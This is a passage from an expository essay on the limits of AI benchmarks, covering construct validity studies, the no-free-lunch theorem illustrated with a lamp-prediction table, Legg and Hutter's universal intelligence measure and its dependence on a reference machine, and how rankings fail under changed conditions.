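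These scores can be used to compare models with people on short, popular, keyboard-controlled games. Drawing conclusions about general intelligence from them depends on the claim about why people design games, which no sample of games can establish. A game may also be popular because of its marketing rather than because it exercises useful skills.

The mix of tasks affects the result even when everyone accepts the population. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports 100 simulations in which researchers built tests of 1,000 questions in four ways, such as drawing evenly from different subjects or copying the mix of topics in an existing benchmark. The overall ranking could stay similar while individual models changed places, and sometimes the best choice of model changed.

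### Whether a test measures what it names

A representative sample is of little use if evaluators misinterpret the score. Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They criticise how people use ImageNet and GLUE, a collection of language tests. Any dataset is finite and reflects its makers' choices, so success on one cannot establish general visual or language understanding.

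Raji and colleagues accept the common task framework for narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where researchers can check whether the test resembles the job, but they object to using it to measure ability in the abstract. They would expect the makers of a truly general test to choose tasks systematically, or on the basis of a theory of the abilities involved, but found that makers mostly used what was available. The Reykjavik group makes a similar complaint about ad hoc tasks, though Raji and colleagues doubt that any dataset could test general ability.

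Bean and colleagues' review of language-model benchmarks shows how common the problem is. About 78% of the papers define what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53% of the papers offer evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers use statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing results.

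Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used a method from the social sciences to test whether 56 benchmarks measure what they are named for, across 53 models. If the names are accurate, two tests of reasoning should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a test of reasoning and a test of knowledge do. Benchmarks of the same capability did rank models similarly, but often no more similarly than benchmarks of different capabilities did. Rankings for reasoning and knowledge, for instance, were hard to tell apart. Benchmarks of the same safety property, such as social bias, often ranked models differently.

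In a statistical model of how well pairs of benchmarks agreed, sharing a scoring format, such as multiple choice, had about twice the effect of sharing a concept. The rankings from a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free answers.

BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that developers report for a new commercial model. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were more like their rankings on reasoning tests than their rankings on other bias tests.

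Desai and colleagues caution that bias may be several different things, in which case two good tests of it could disagree. Reasoning and knowledge may also be distinct even if the same models lead in both, just as history and chemistry are distinct subjects even though pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other.

Disagreement between tests does the most harm when models are close. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports rankings of 13 models under different combinations of benchmark and scoring method. The models in the middle moved the most, and one designed for finance moved across nine places. A buyer choosing between two middling models could easily find that two tests rank them in opposite orders.

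Checking validity also requires some analysis of tasks. To explain the BBQ result, Desai and colleagues had to work out what answering its questions involves, and the answer format, which strongly affected their rankings, is a property of the task. They analyzed tasks case by case, which was enough to find the fault in BBQ but gives limited guidance to anyone building a new benchmark.

### A general score needs weights

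Even with a valid test of every task, evaluators would have to decide how much each task counts before they could combine the results into one general score. Counting all possible tasks equally does not work because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and others proved in several versions in the 1990s.

A lamp can illustrate it. The lamp is either on or off each day, and after seeing days 1 and 2, a system must predict day 3. One system always predicts "same as day 2", and another always predicts "opposite of day 2". There are eight possible histories:

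| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Which system is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | Same |
| On | On | Off | Opposite |
| On | Off | On | Opposite |
| On | Off | Off | Same |
| Off | On | On | Same |
| Off | On | Off | Opposite |
| Off | Off | On | Opposite |
| Off | Off | Off | Same |

Each system is right in four of the eight cases. Any other system would be too, because the first two days always leave two possible continuations and a prediction can match only one. The theorem extends this to learning in general. Averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, every method does equally well on cases it has not seen.

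One system can score higher than another only if some histories count more than others. If the two in which the lamp never changes count double, "same" scores 60% and "opposite" 40%. If the two in which it changes every day count double instead, the scores are reversed. Real lamps are more like the first case, but the evaluator has to put that fact about the world into the weights.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a general rule for the weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their point is that Garry Kasparov would still play well if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue would need substantial help from its engineers. They include every environment that a computer could simulate, and simpler ones count for more. An agent π has the score

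Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 20 bits counts about a thousandth as much as one that needs 10. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program, but it shows what a complete answer to the weighting problem would look like.

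The length of a program depends on the language, or more precisely on the *reference machine* that runs it. A lamp that never changes is simple in a language with a short command for "repeat", but a lamp that changes every day may be simpler if the language has a short command for "alternate". A difference of 20 bits hardly matters for the complexity of a large file, but it changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

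*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score under a given set of weights, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different reference machine. Any computable way of behaving, even a foolish one, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitable machine. Leike and Hutter show this by giving most of the weight to an environment that provides normal rewards as long as the agent behaves in the chosen way, and never rewards it again once it deviates. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

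A defender could reasonably reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, but Leike and Hutter note that no one has found an agreed way to identify a natural one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore treats the score as relative to a stated choice of weights.

Everyone who reports a general score must decide how much each task counts. OpenAI used wages to select occupations but gave each occupation the same number of tasks, so a simple average counts a small occupation as much as a large one. Ying and colleagues want to base the weights on what people create and enjoy. They reject weights like Legg and Hutter's because most of the weight would go to games that no human would build or want to play. A theory of tasks could describe tasks more precisely but would not determine their importance. Evaluators can postpone the decision by reporting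 a profile instead of a single score, as with demand scales, until someone has to choose the best system.

### Failure under new conditions

Task theorists can still fairly reply that rankings and samples describe performance under the conditions of the test, while many users need to know where a system will fail when conditions change. Before Recht and colleagues collected their new images, no one could tell from ImageNet's rankings that accuracy would drop by more than ten points. The researchers found the linear relationship between old and new scores only by testing the models again.

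A change of conditions can also reverse a ranking. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a leaderboard for AI models used in engineering, cites earlier findings on how well models predict from tables of data. Methods based on decision trees lead when there is plenty of training data, but a model pretrained on other data wins when there is very little. *PhysicsBench* therefore ranks models separately for each amount of data, which was possible because its makers already knew that the amount matters.

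Jo and Wilson reworded benchmark questions in natural ways and found that, within a single benchmark, a model's success rate on a new question typically differed from its average by 10 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Even a correct average may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will do on the next question.

Supporters of sampling can answer that evaluators should sample from the new conditions too. That works when there are few conditions and failures do little harm. But ten conditions with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, and 100 trials of each would take nearly 6 million runs. If evaluators knew which conditions matter and which act independently, they could skip most of these runs. Ruling out rare failures by sampling also takes many runs. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about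 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the result applies only to the conditions tested.

This reply shows how useful a theory of tasks would be, but not that anyone has one. For language models, researchers have found only narrow relations between task properties and success, like the formula for repetitive puzzles, or approximate ones, like predictions from demand ratings. An evaluator whose task fits neither has to use a list of conditions instead, like the operational design domain of a driverless car.
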